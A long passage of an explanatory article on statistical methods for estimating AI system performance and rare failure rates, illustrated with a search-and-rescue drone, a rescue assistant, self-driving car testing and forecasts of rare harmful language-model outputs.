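A team's call-out records, matched with weather records, are a good starting point for estimating the shares. *Test-Time Coverage* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to count conditions in unsorted recordings. One AI model writes captions for clips from driving logs. A language model then breaks the captions into short statements, such as "The road is wet", and merges those that mean the same, so that software can count them. Chang and colleagues use the counts to choose training data, but testers could also use such counts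 as weights. Their recordings were selected to show difficult scenes, though, so their counts don't describe ordinary driving.

They also count single statements, but the estimate requires the share of searches for each combination of statements. In the summer column, 25% of searches are in rain and 20% are at night. If storms tend to arrive in the evening, rainy nights could make up 15% of searches instead of 5% without changing either total. The estimate would then fall from 91.65% to 88.45%.

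### Conditions that nobody tested

Winter also brings snow, which the company has not tested. Suppose snow makes up a tenth of winter use and the other conditions keep their proportions. The tested conditions then contribute 0.9 × 80.9% = 72.8%. Snow adds between 0 points, if the model finds nobody in snow, and 10 points, if it finds everyone. Based on the data alone, the winter figure could therefore be anywhere from 72.8% to 82.8%.

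This range is as wide as the untested share, so more photographs of rain or darkness won't narrow it. The engineers could assume that snow is no harder than a rainy night and no easier than a dry day, which would give a range of 78.3 to 82.3%. But guesses of this kind have a poor record, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani's results for smoke and dust showed.

A small test in snow would be more useful. If the team needs 80% in winter, the model has to find at least 72% of people in snow. If it found the person in 40 of 50 snow photographs, the estimated rate for snow would be between about 69 and 91%. That would put the winter figure between 79.7 and 81.9%, ignoring chance error in the other conditions. The low end still falls just below 80%, but the range narrows from 10 points to about 2.

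### When a result carries over to another population

The weighted estimate depends on the assumption that, within each condition, the model succeeds as often in the field as it did in the test. Defence testers have reason to doubt this. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that contractors and developers do much of their testing in controlled settings, which may leave out the complications of real operations.

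A single unrecorded factor can break the assumption. Suppose that 90% of the volunteers in the dry-day test wore orange, and that the model found 96% of them and 86% of the others, or 95% overall. If only 10% of missing people wear orange, the model will find 0.1 × 96% + 0.9 × 86% = 87% of people on dry days in the field. The engineers have the right shares for light and weather, but their dry-day figure is still 8 points too high because fewer people wear orange in the field than in the test.

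The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed general rules for deciding when a result from one population applies to another, a property they call transportability. Their method starts with a diagram in which each arrow means "affects". For the search drone, a simple version has two paths:

test or field → light and weather → photograph → person found

test or field → clothing → photograph → person found

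Arrows run from the label "test or field" to everything that differs between the two populations. The success rates carry over to the field if no open path leads from that label to the result once the engineers hold the recorded factors fixed. Comparing dry days with dry days closes the upper path. The lower path stays open until the engineers also record clothing in both the test and the field and weight by it. They could instead remove the difference in clothing by asking volunteers to dress as walkers do.

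Weighting can't help with conditions that the test didn't include. If the company sells the drone with a new camera, it has no success rates for that camera. But if the new camera differs only in how sharp its pictures are, and the test photographs vary in sharpness, the engineers can still make an estimate by treating sharpness as the condition and weighting by that.

Weighting by an extra factor can distort the estimate if that factor is partly a consequence of the result. Suppose the engineers treat "the drone made a second pass" as a condition. Operators mostly order a second pass because the model has marked something, so success in that condition will be high whatever the weather.

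The diagram is a set of assumptions, and the test data can't show that an arrow is missing. The engineers can check the diagram only by comparing a few forecasts with what happens in the field.

### How many tests the estimate is worth

Weighting makes some tests count for more than others. In the summer estimate, dry days have a share of 60% in the field and 25% in the test, so each dry-day photograph counts 2.4 times. Photographs of rainy days, dry nights and rainy nights count 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 times. The heavily weighted results then dominate the answer, and the rest add little. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

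1,000² / [250 × (2.4² + 0.8² + 0.6² + 0.2²)] = 1,000,000 / 1,700 = 588

For summer, the 1,000 tests count as about 588. For winter, where the shares are more even, they count as about 962.

This rule of thumb treats results as equally variable in every condition. Calculated separately for each condition, the 95% margin of error is 1.9 points for summer and 2.3 for winter. The summer estimate is more certain despite its smaller effective sample because most of its weight falls on dry days, when the model nearly always succeeds. The winter estimate gives a large weight to rainy nights, when the model succeeds about half the time.

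Clustering usually costs more than weighting. So far, every photograph has shown a different person on a separate occasion. Suppose instead that the 1,000 images come from 20 flights, with 50 images each. Images from one flight share the same haze, the same pilot and often the same person, so their results tend to agree. If the correlation between two results from the same flight is 0.1, the effective sample size is

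1,000 / (1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1) = 1,000 / 5.9 ≈ 169

A correlation of 0.1 between images from the same flight removes five-sixths of the information in 1,000 images from 20 flights, leaving the equivalent of about 170 independent images. Taking more images on each flight helps little, because even an unlimited number from 20 flights would be equivalent to at most 200 independent images. Spreading the same 1,000 images over 100 flights would raise the equivalent number to 526.

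The effect is worst when estimating the success rate for a single condition. If five of the 20 flights took place on rainy nights, their 250 images provide only as much information as about 42 independent images, and the margin of error on the 55% success rate grows from 6 points to 15. Even 15 points is optimistic, because five flights are too few to reliably measure the correlation between images from the same flight.

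### Treating test questions as a sample

Tests of language models have a similar problem, with questions in place of flights. Suppose the rescue service's assistant answers 288 of 320 test questions acceptably, or 90%, and succeeds on the same ones every time the instructors repeat the test. The service then knows the assistant's accuracy on those questions exactly. But it wants to predict accuracy on questions that volunteers have yet to ask, and another 320 questions of the same kind might have given 87% or 93%.

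In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these two quantities benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) and generalised accuracy (performance across the wider set of similar questions). According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, evaluators often publish a single percentage without making clear which of the two they mean.

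Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy come out similar, but their margins of error differ. Keller and colleagues compared the two using results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the margins for generalised accuracy were wider because they allow for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions in general. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a valid margin for generalised accuracy (about 3.3 points for the assistant) but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy.

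Keller and colleagues also recommend generalised linear mixed models, which other fields have long used. In a simple version, the chance of a right answer is

P(right) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance if its ability is two units higher. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a population of possible questions, so it can estimate performance on questions outside the benchmark. In NIST's examples, it gave narrower margins of error than simple averages did. However, it requires more assumptions about the data, and testers can check only some of them.

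The same analysis separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. They answered repeated questions more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but their success varied more from one question to the next. For a more precise score, a tester should mainly write new questions for a task like the tables, while repeated runs help more with the logic task.

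Graders and prompts are samples too. For benchmarks graded by a language model, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) splits the variation in scores among systems, questions, graders and repeated runs. Some graders favour particular systems. If one grader favours the rescue assistant over a rival by 3 points, only adding graders will reduce that bias, even if the test has ten times as many questions.

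Testers can avoid this uncertainty by narrowing the claim. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) examines a panel of three language models that rated how appropriately language learners had expressed themselves. The panel's reliability (1 is perfect) was 0.93 if the claim covered any capable model and 0.98 if it covered only those three. Both figures are correct, but testers who report the higher one should state that it applies only to that panel.

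Generalised accuracy may still differ from field performance, because volunteers on a hillside may ask questions unlike those in the benchmark. To estimate field performance, the service needs to weight its results by how often volunteers ask each kind of question.

### Reading field accuracy off a line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) suggested that ordinary test scores might predict performance on shifted data. The researchers trained more than 3,000 image models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. The shifts included new photographs collected in the same way as the old, satellite images from later years, and wildlife pictures from cameras in new places. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, but when the researchers plotted the two accuracies against each other, the models often lay almost exactly on a straight line.

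The line relating scores on familiar data to scores on shifted data appears when both are plotted on a stretched scale, on which 50%, 84% and 97.7% are equally far apart. If a shift lowers scores by one step on this scale, a model that scores 97.7% on familiar data will score 84% on the shifted data, and one that scores 84% will score 50%. A tester who has both scores for a dozen older models can draw the line, then use it to estimate a new model's score on the shifted data from its score on familiar data.

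The line accounted for more than 99% of the variation on new versions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and for 98% on the satellite images. On the wildlife pictures, it accounted for 88% among models first trained on a large general collection, but only 54% among models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. They trained models to recognise tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital. Models that scored 95% on familiar samples scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on the new ones. The spread remained when they averaged each kind of model's results over ten training runs. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models had already failed in a similar way in Indiana.

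*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) provides a later counterexample. For image models trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy and other conventional measures on familiar images only weakly predicted how well the models' learned features served to classify different kinds of object. This task is harder than the ones Miller and colleagues set, because the objects were new. All the models also scored between 88 and 95% on familiar images, and any correlation looks weaker over such a narrow range. But a company choosing between its own best versions usually compares scores over a range at least as narrow.

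The line plausibly arises because models often gain accuracy by learning features that work in both places. A shortcut that works in only one place breaks the pattern. The drone company could use a line drawn from earlier versions to make a rough forecast of how a similar new version would perform under the same kind of shift. It would have no basis for using that line after adding a new camera or switching to a model trained on different data.

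### Estimating accuracy without labels

Once a team starts flying, the company can collect thousands of field photographs, but nobody has labelled them with the true positions of people. Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data.

Importance weighting extends the weighted estimate to many measured features at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that labelled test examples count for more if their features are common in the new data, and for less if they are rare. The method assumes that the relation between inputs and right answers has not changed. For example, if a certain dark shape was a person four times in ten in the test, it must still be a person four times in ten in the field.

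Other methods use the model's confidence. Suppose a model that sorts photographs into "person" and "no person" is right on 95% of labelled photographs, and its confidence is above 0.6 on 95% of them. If its confidence is above 0.6 on only 80% of the field photographs, the engineers estimate its accuracy there at 80%. The method fails when the model is confidently wrong, as it may be if it has learned to label any photograph without orange in it "no person".

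Disagreement between models can also be used to estimate the error rate. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 were wrong on about 24% of ordinary photographs, and pairs of copies disagreed on 25%, so the disagreement rate would have been a close estimate. In theory, the match depends on calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time.

*ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that calibration failed on two shifted collections of images. Agreement still ranked models almost correctly by accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Such a ranking would help the company choose between two versions of its model, but it doesn't show that the estimated accuracies were right. A method that overstated every model's accuracy by 20 points would rank them just as well.

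*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that these confidence and agreement methods take all their evidence from the model under test, whose predictions may become biased when the data shift. The researchers therefore add a second, more general model as an independent source of evidence. This should help where the second model makes different mistakes, but not where both models make the same ones.

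No label-free method can work for every shift. Suppose two hillsides produce identical photographs, but the dark shapes in them are rocks on one hillside and people under grey blankets on the other. The model gives identical outputs for both, so any method that uses only photographs and outputs must give the same estimate for both. The model's true success differs between the hillsides, so at least one estimate is wrong. Every label-free method therefore assumes that some kinds of change don't occur.

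Testers usually can't check that assumption from the same data. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that identifying the type of shift from unlabelled data is generally difficult or impossible. Photographs may be darker, for instance, because more searches happen at night or because the lens is dirty. Weighting by brightness suits the first case but may give a badly wrong estimate in the second, because dirt can hide a person in a way that darkness doesn't.

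Another difficulty is that the search drone produces no mark, and so no confidence score, when it misses someone. The company therefore needs the true positions of some people in the photographs. It could use the rescuers, who appear in many photographs and often carry devices that record where they are. But rescuers wear bright jackets and stand upright, so the drone would probably detect them more often than it detects missing people, and the engineers would have to record clothing and posture before using the rescuers' detection rate.

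### Predicting success from what a task demands

A language model has too many possible tasks to test condition by condition. A more promising approach is to describe tasks by the abilities they require, so that results on some tasks help forecast performance on others. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare this to the high jump in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. We can predict an athlete's next jump far better if we know she can clear two metres than if we know she cleared 85% of her past attempts at unknown heights.

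*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for the demands a question makes, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. The researchers used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and tested 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because the second demand exceeds its ability on that scale.

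To forecast individual answers, the researchers trained a separate program for each language model on the demand levels and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They compared this approach with two programs that used the text of the question instead. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. The averages give more weight to the stronger models.

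| Forecast uses | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, through a retrained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, through averaged word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, forecasts based on the demand levels were no better than those from the retrained language model. On new benchmarks they were clearly better, while the simplest method did slightly worse than guessing. The forecasts still lost much of their predictive power on new benchmarks, especially for models that reason step by step. For OpenAI's o1, AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses largely to gaps in the range of demands their questions cover, including a shortage of very hard questions. That shortage matters more now because the strongest model in the study already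 answered 84% of the questions correctly, and current models would probably leave few failures to learn from.

The work has since appeared in *Nature*. Microsoft, one of the organisations involved, reports in *ADeLe* that the method predicts success on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That is useful but less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions in the preprint's collection correctly. Always predicting success would therefore have been 71% accurate on those questions.

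For a field average, calibration matters more than ranking. A forecast that gave every question a 90% chance could not rank the questions, but its average would be exactly right for a model that succeeds 90% of the time. The demand-based forecasts were well calibrated, with an average gap between predicted and observed success rates of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. The rescue service could therefore log volunteers' questions, rate each question's demands and average the forecasts. It should allow for an error larger than 4 points, because that figure is an average over many questions and one new setting may be worse.

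Agents' performance has proved harder to predict. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted which programming tasks coding agents would complete. They estimated each task's difficulty from its description, the surrounding code, the tests and a known solution. They modelled an agent's ability as the sum of its language model's ability and a contribution from its scaffold, the software through which the model acts. Their predictions had an AUC of 0.84 on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When they held out a whole benchmark, their best AUCs were 0.70 on one benchmark and 0.74 on another, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for a forecast that used only each language model's past success rate.

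These figures need careful interpretation because strong agents succeed more often on almost every task. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) showed that a forecast that gives every task the same difficulty can still reach an AUC of 0.72 by distinguishing strong agents from weak ones. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raises the AUC to 0.81, although the forecast still can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. This problem doesn't arise in the same form in Zhou and colleagues' results, which they calculated separately for each language model.

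Krsteski and Meyer measured how well predictions ranked tasks by difficulty within a benchmark, using 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.40 when the predictor had already seen other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.23 when it had not. Predictions this weak might help a tester decide which tasks to try first, but they can't replace trying them. The errors are also useful, because a task that proves much harder than predicted may be impossible or wrongly graded.

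Test results transfer better between similar tasks. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimates fine-grained abilities from one benchmark and uses them to predict answers on another, with average AUCs of 0.77 to 0.86 for 41 models. But the benchmarks all consisted of mathematics questions, so the results provide little evidence about whether success in mathematics predicts success in a different task, such as reading equipment manuals.

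Applying any of this to a workplace requires a description of the work. Ideally, Prunty and colleagues would rate real tasks on the same scales as benchmark questions, but they found this rarely feasible because few organisations have suitable records and employees can't rate everything they do. Instead, they asked 410 employees in six fields of work how important each of 18 abilities was to their activities, then combined the answers with the measured abilities of six AI systems. The resulting score measures how strong a system is in the abilities that matter most to a job, but not whether it is strong enough to do the job. Prunty and colleagues therefore use the score to choose candidates for a trial, much as an employer might use an aptitude test before a probationary period.

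## Searching for failures and bounding rare ones

A fault that affects one missing person in 5,000 barely changes the search drone's average performance, and a test on 1,000 random field photographs of different people has only an 18% chance of including anyone affected.

Average and worst-case performance need different tests. Testers estimate the average by sampling conditions roughly as often as they occur in the field, or by correcting the results for any difference in frequency. When looking for the worst cases, they run most of their tests in conditions where they expect the system to perform badly.

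### Using each result to choose the next test

In an adaptive search, testers use the results so far to choose what to test next. They start with an adjustable source of test cases, such as a simulator or a program that generates inputs. The drone's engineers could use software that draws a person on a hillside from any height, in any light and weather. For a language model, the generator might be a second model that writes requests.

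The search also needs a score for how close each case came to failure, because a record of hits and misses can't guide it until the first miss. Suppose the search drone's model assigns each possible spot a confidence between 0 and 1 and marks the spots above 0.5. The engineers can then use its average confidence at the person's true position as the score.

Between 68 and 72 metres the model finds only 60% of people, a weakness that interpolation missed. To look for it, the engineers simulate 50 photographs at each of six heights, then let the software pick further heights near the lowest score:

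| Round | Height | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | 0.90 |
| 1 | 45 m | 0.89 |
| 1 | 60 m | 0.86 |
| 1 | 75 m | 0.74 |
| 1 | 90 m | 0.85 |
| 1 | 105 m | 0.83 |
| 2 | 70 m | 0.52 |
| 2 | 80 m | 0.84 |

At 75 metres the model still finds about nine people in ten, so a count of misses would look ordinary. But the model's confidence dips there, so the search tries 70 metres next and finds the fault after testing eight heights in total. Testing ten random heights would probably have missed it.

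The search worked because confidence began to fall before the height reached the band. If confidence had stayed at 0.86 up to the edge, the search would have done no better than chance. A search that always tests near the lowest score can also find one weakness and miss others, so testers usually reserve some tests for settings far from any they have tried.

An automated search also tends to find the easiest failure. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a program that learned by trial and error to make a simulated self-driving car fail. It found that dense fog disabled the car's perception and made it stop mid-drive. The first such failure is useful to know about, but a program rewarded for every failure may keep producing fog. Engineers can limit the search to the operating envelope, or lower the reward for failures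 that resemble earlier ones.

### Confirming a failure on the real system

Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* that a failure in simulation may be caused by the artificial sensor data, in which case it would not occur on the road. They wrote software that searches labelled real recordings for scenes matching the simulated one, so that testers can check whether the system fails on those too. The drone's engineers could run the same check on any real photographs taken from about 70 metres, and if they have none, they could fly at that height to take some.

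*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compares simulated cases with runs on a test track. Researchers took two cases that had failed in simulation and ran them on the track, for eight runs in total. Five runs were unsafe, including one that ended in a collision. In another case, which the simulator had rated safe, the closest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres on the track. In a further case, the closest distance ranged from 3 to 14 metres between runs of the same test.

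Simulators are better for finding failures than for ruling them out. Once a failure found in simulation has been reproduced on the real system, the simulator's accuracy no longer matters. But a search that finds no failures is only as convincing as the simulator. Porter, Bieber and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report on testing military systems, note that some are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They suggest fielding the least risky function first, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with riskier functions.

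A simulator used to estimate how often failures happen must also produce each situation as often as it occurs in the real world. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a traffic simulator that reproduces the rate, type and severity of real crashes. Its developers caution that people may drive differently around a self-driving car, and that the simulator would then need extending.

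### Recovering a rate from a deliberately hard test

If an adaptive search finds 40 failures in 500 tests, the 8% failure rate is not an estimate of how often the system fails in use, because the search favoured tests likely to fail. A better search could find 100 failures in 500 tests of the same system. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that searching for extreme failures can reveal where and how a language model fails, but not how probable such failures are among prompts chosen independently of the search.

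Testers can get a rate if they make hard cases more common by a known amount and then undo the change in the calculation. This is importance sampling. The weights are the same as in the field estimate, the case's share in the field divided by its share in the test:

failure rate = (1/n) Σ (1 if test i failed, otherwise 0) × (field share / test share)

In summer, 5% of the people the drone photographs appear on rainy nights, when the model misses 45% of them. Its overall miss rate is 100% − 91.65% = 8.35%. The engineers plan 200 tests and raise the share of rainy nights to 50%. They keep the other three conditions in their usual proportions to each other, and the model misses an average of 6.42% of people across those conditions. Each rainy-night test gets a weight of 5/50 = 0.1, and every other test gets a weight of 95/50 = 1.9.

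| | Tests | Expected misses | Weight | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy nights | 100 | 45 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Everything else | 100 | 6.42 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Total | 200 | 51.42 | | 16.7 |

The raw miss rate is 51.42 / 200 = 26%. The weighted rate is 16.7 / 200 = 8.35%, which is correct.

The harder test includes 100 photographs from rainy nights instead of the 10 that a random sample would contain, which shrinks the margin of error for that condition from 31 points to 10. But the margin on the overall rate grows from 3.8 points to 4.6, because the new plan tests the other conditions less. Most misses happen in those conditions, since the drone flies in them much more often. The margin on the overall rate would have been smallest with about 10% of the photographs taken on rainy nights.

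Importance sampling needs far fewer tests than random testing when nearly all failures come from a small, known group of situations. Suppose a system fails only in situations that make up 0.1% of its use, and fails in a tenth of those. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so testers would need about 100,000 random tests to see ten failures. If they draw half their tests from those situations, 200 tests will produce about ten failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.1%/50% = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.002 / 200, or 1 in 10,000.

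As with any weighting, the altered test must still be able to produce every situation in which the system could fail in the field. A single failure can also dominate the estimate if it occurs in a situation that is common in the field but very rare in the test. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) warns that the estimate may not reach an accurate value when the number of tests is strictly limited.

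*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another approach, which splits a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Suppose a danger score passes 0.5 in a tenth of field cases, 0.7 in a tenth of those, and 0.9 in a tenth of those, and a tenth of the last group fail. The failure rate is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and the testers could estimate each step from a few hundred cases. At every step they need fresh cases that have passed the previous level, in the same proportions as in the field, which a simulator can supply but a rescue team can't.

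### Self-driving cars in accelerated traffic

Researchers have taken importance sampling furthest with self-driving cars, which crash so rarely that ordinary test drives reveal little. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built simulated highway traffic from recordings of human drivers. Every simulated second, for each manoeuvre open to each nearby vehicle, their software multiplied how often people make that manoeuvre by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. It then made the vehicle with the highest result more likely to do something risky and let all the others drive normally. The software altered fewer than 2% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres.

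Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose the risky moments at which to alter the traffic around the car. In their main experiment, each test was a simulated 400-metre drive. The car crashed in about 1 test in 310 in the altered traffic and 1 in 6.3 million in natural traffic, so each crash in the altered traffic was weighted on average as about a twenty-thousandth of a natural one. With this weighting, the two methods agreed on the overall crash rate and on the types and severity of crashes. Reaching a set precision took about 91,000 tests in the altered traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic.

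To check the method, the researchers ran 234 million tests in natural traffic. At 1 crash in 6.3 million tests, that is only about 37 crashes, too few to reveal a disagreement much smaller than a third. Both results also came from a simulator, so their agreement is good evidence that the weights recover the simulator's crash rate, but it doesn't show that cars on real roads would crash at that rate.

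The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks and had it respond to simulated traffic. The estimate of its crash rate reached the required precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculate that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, too many to run, so the two estimates can't be checked directly. Feng and colleagues also varied mainly the traffic and the road layout, and including weather would require more data.

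### What the road data add

Driverless taxis have covered enough distance for people to count their crashes directly. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company's own analysis found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over those miles, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The results have been fairly stable as the mileage has grown. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises a peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

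The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than people, though the sample was small.

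These figures require no simulator or weights, so they are much stronger evidence about use than any test. They still depend on the conditions in which the cars drove. If Waymo moved half its Phoenix cars to San Francisco, the overall reduction would probably shrink, even with the same software. IIHS limits its findings to the vehicles it studied, so they aren't evidence about another company's car. They also don't validate the accelerated tests, because Feng and colleagues tested different cars. A useful check would be to forecast one car's crash rate with accelerated tests, publish the forecast, and then count that car's crashes on the road.

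Road data also become available only after crashes have happened. Before release, a developer often has only a series of tests without a failure.

### What a clean run of tests can exclude

Suppose the mountain-rescue service's instructors test its assistant on a random sample of 300 questions that volunteers really ask, and find no dangerous answers. The true rate of dangerous answers could be zero, or low enough that none appeared in the sample.

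If each answer has a probability p of being dangerous, independently of the others, the probability of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

(Here and below, log is the natural logarithm.) When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

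p ≈ 3 / n

When no test has failed, statisticians estimate an upper limit on the failure rate with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of tests. After 300 clean tests, a rate of about 1% is still possible. To exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean tests. At a million uses a day, even that rate would mean 100 failures daily.

One failure in n tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7 / n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 tests. If testers repair a failure found on test 29,000, they can't count the other 28,999 tests as clean tests of the repaired system, because those tests were run on the earlier version.

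A test with no failures rules out a smaller range of failure rates when its cases are clustered. With 50 photographs per flight and the same correlation of 0.1 as before, 30,000 drone photographs provide about as much information as 5,100 independent ones, so finding no failures would rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 1,700.

The rule of three also requires tests drawn at random from the field distribution. An adaptive search that runs 30,000 tests without a failure is reassuring, but the rule doesn't apply to it because its cases aren't a random sample. Replaying recorded requests avoids that problem, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* notes that this method also loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

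### Forecasting the worst query from near-failures

The rule of three uses only whether each test failed. Testers can learn more about a language model by repeating requests, because the same request can produce different answers. If they send one request 1,000 times and get a single bad answer, they can estimate its failure probability at about 0.001, whereas sending it once would almost certainly have produced a success.

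Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures in far more queries than anyone has tested. They estimate the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then look at how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. To make the growth follow a straight line, they convert each probability to a score:

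ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, from −1.93 when p is 0.001 to −1.53 when p is 0.01 and 0.37 when p is 0.5. Any score, however high, converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can't exceed 100%.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For many distributions, high scores thin out at a steady exponential rate. The logarithm of S is then close to a straight line at the top end, where a is negative because higher scores are rarer:

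log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The worst of n queries scores about as high as the level that one query in n exceeds, where S = 1/n. Substituting 1/n for S gives

−log n = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints log n − b in this last line, but the line before it gives log n + b. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) solve the same equation in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* and get a plus sign.

Suppose the worst query in 100 fails with probability 0.001, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 0.01. A line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. Its forecasts are easy to check by hand, because every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same amount, here two-thirds:

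| Queries | −log p | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.129 (forecast) |

With the printed sign, the formula would forecast 0.99 for 10,000 queries. It would also give 0.97 for the first 100 queries, where the measured value is 0.001. The sign is probably wrong only in the printed formula, since forecasts made with that sign could not have been as accurate as the researchers report.

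Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores. They tested the method on whether Claude models from 2024 would give out harmful information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

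The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have been very wrong. For the worst of 10,000, increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from a factor of about 140 to a factor of about 19.

A model may still be unsafe when the forecast risk for its worst query is low, because many small risks add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a failure probability of only 0.00003, the chance of at least one failure is 95%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude using 1,000 test queries.

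All these forecasts assume that test queries and field queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from past use or a small trial, but acknowledge that people may start using a model in new ways and that hostile users may adapt to it. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but a developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million.

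### Later tests of these forecasts

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate each query's risk with less computation than sending the query many times, then uses the estimates to forecast the highest risk among unseen queries. It used 7,725 queries, made by rewording 309 originals 25 times each, and split them at random into 30% for testing and 70% to represent the field. This was an easy test of the forecast because the field set was little more than twice as large as the test set, and the random split would have put rewordings of nearly every original in both.

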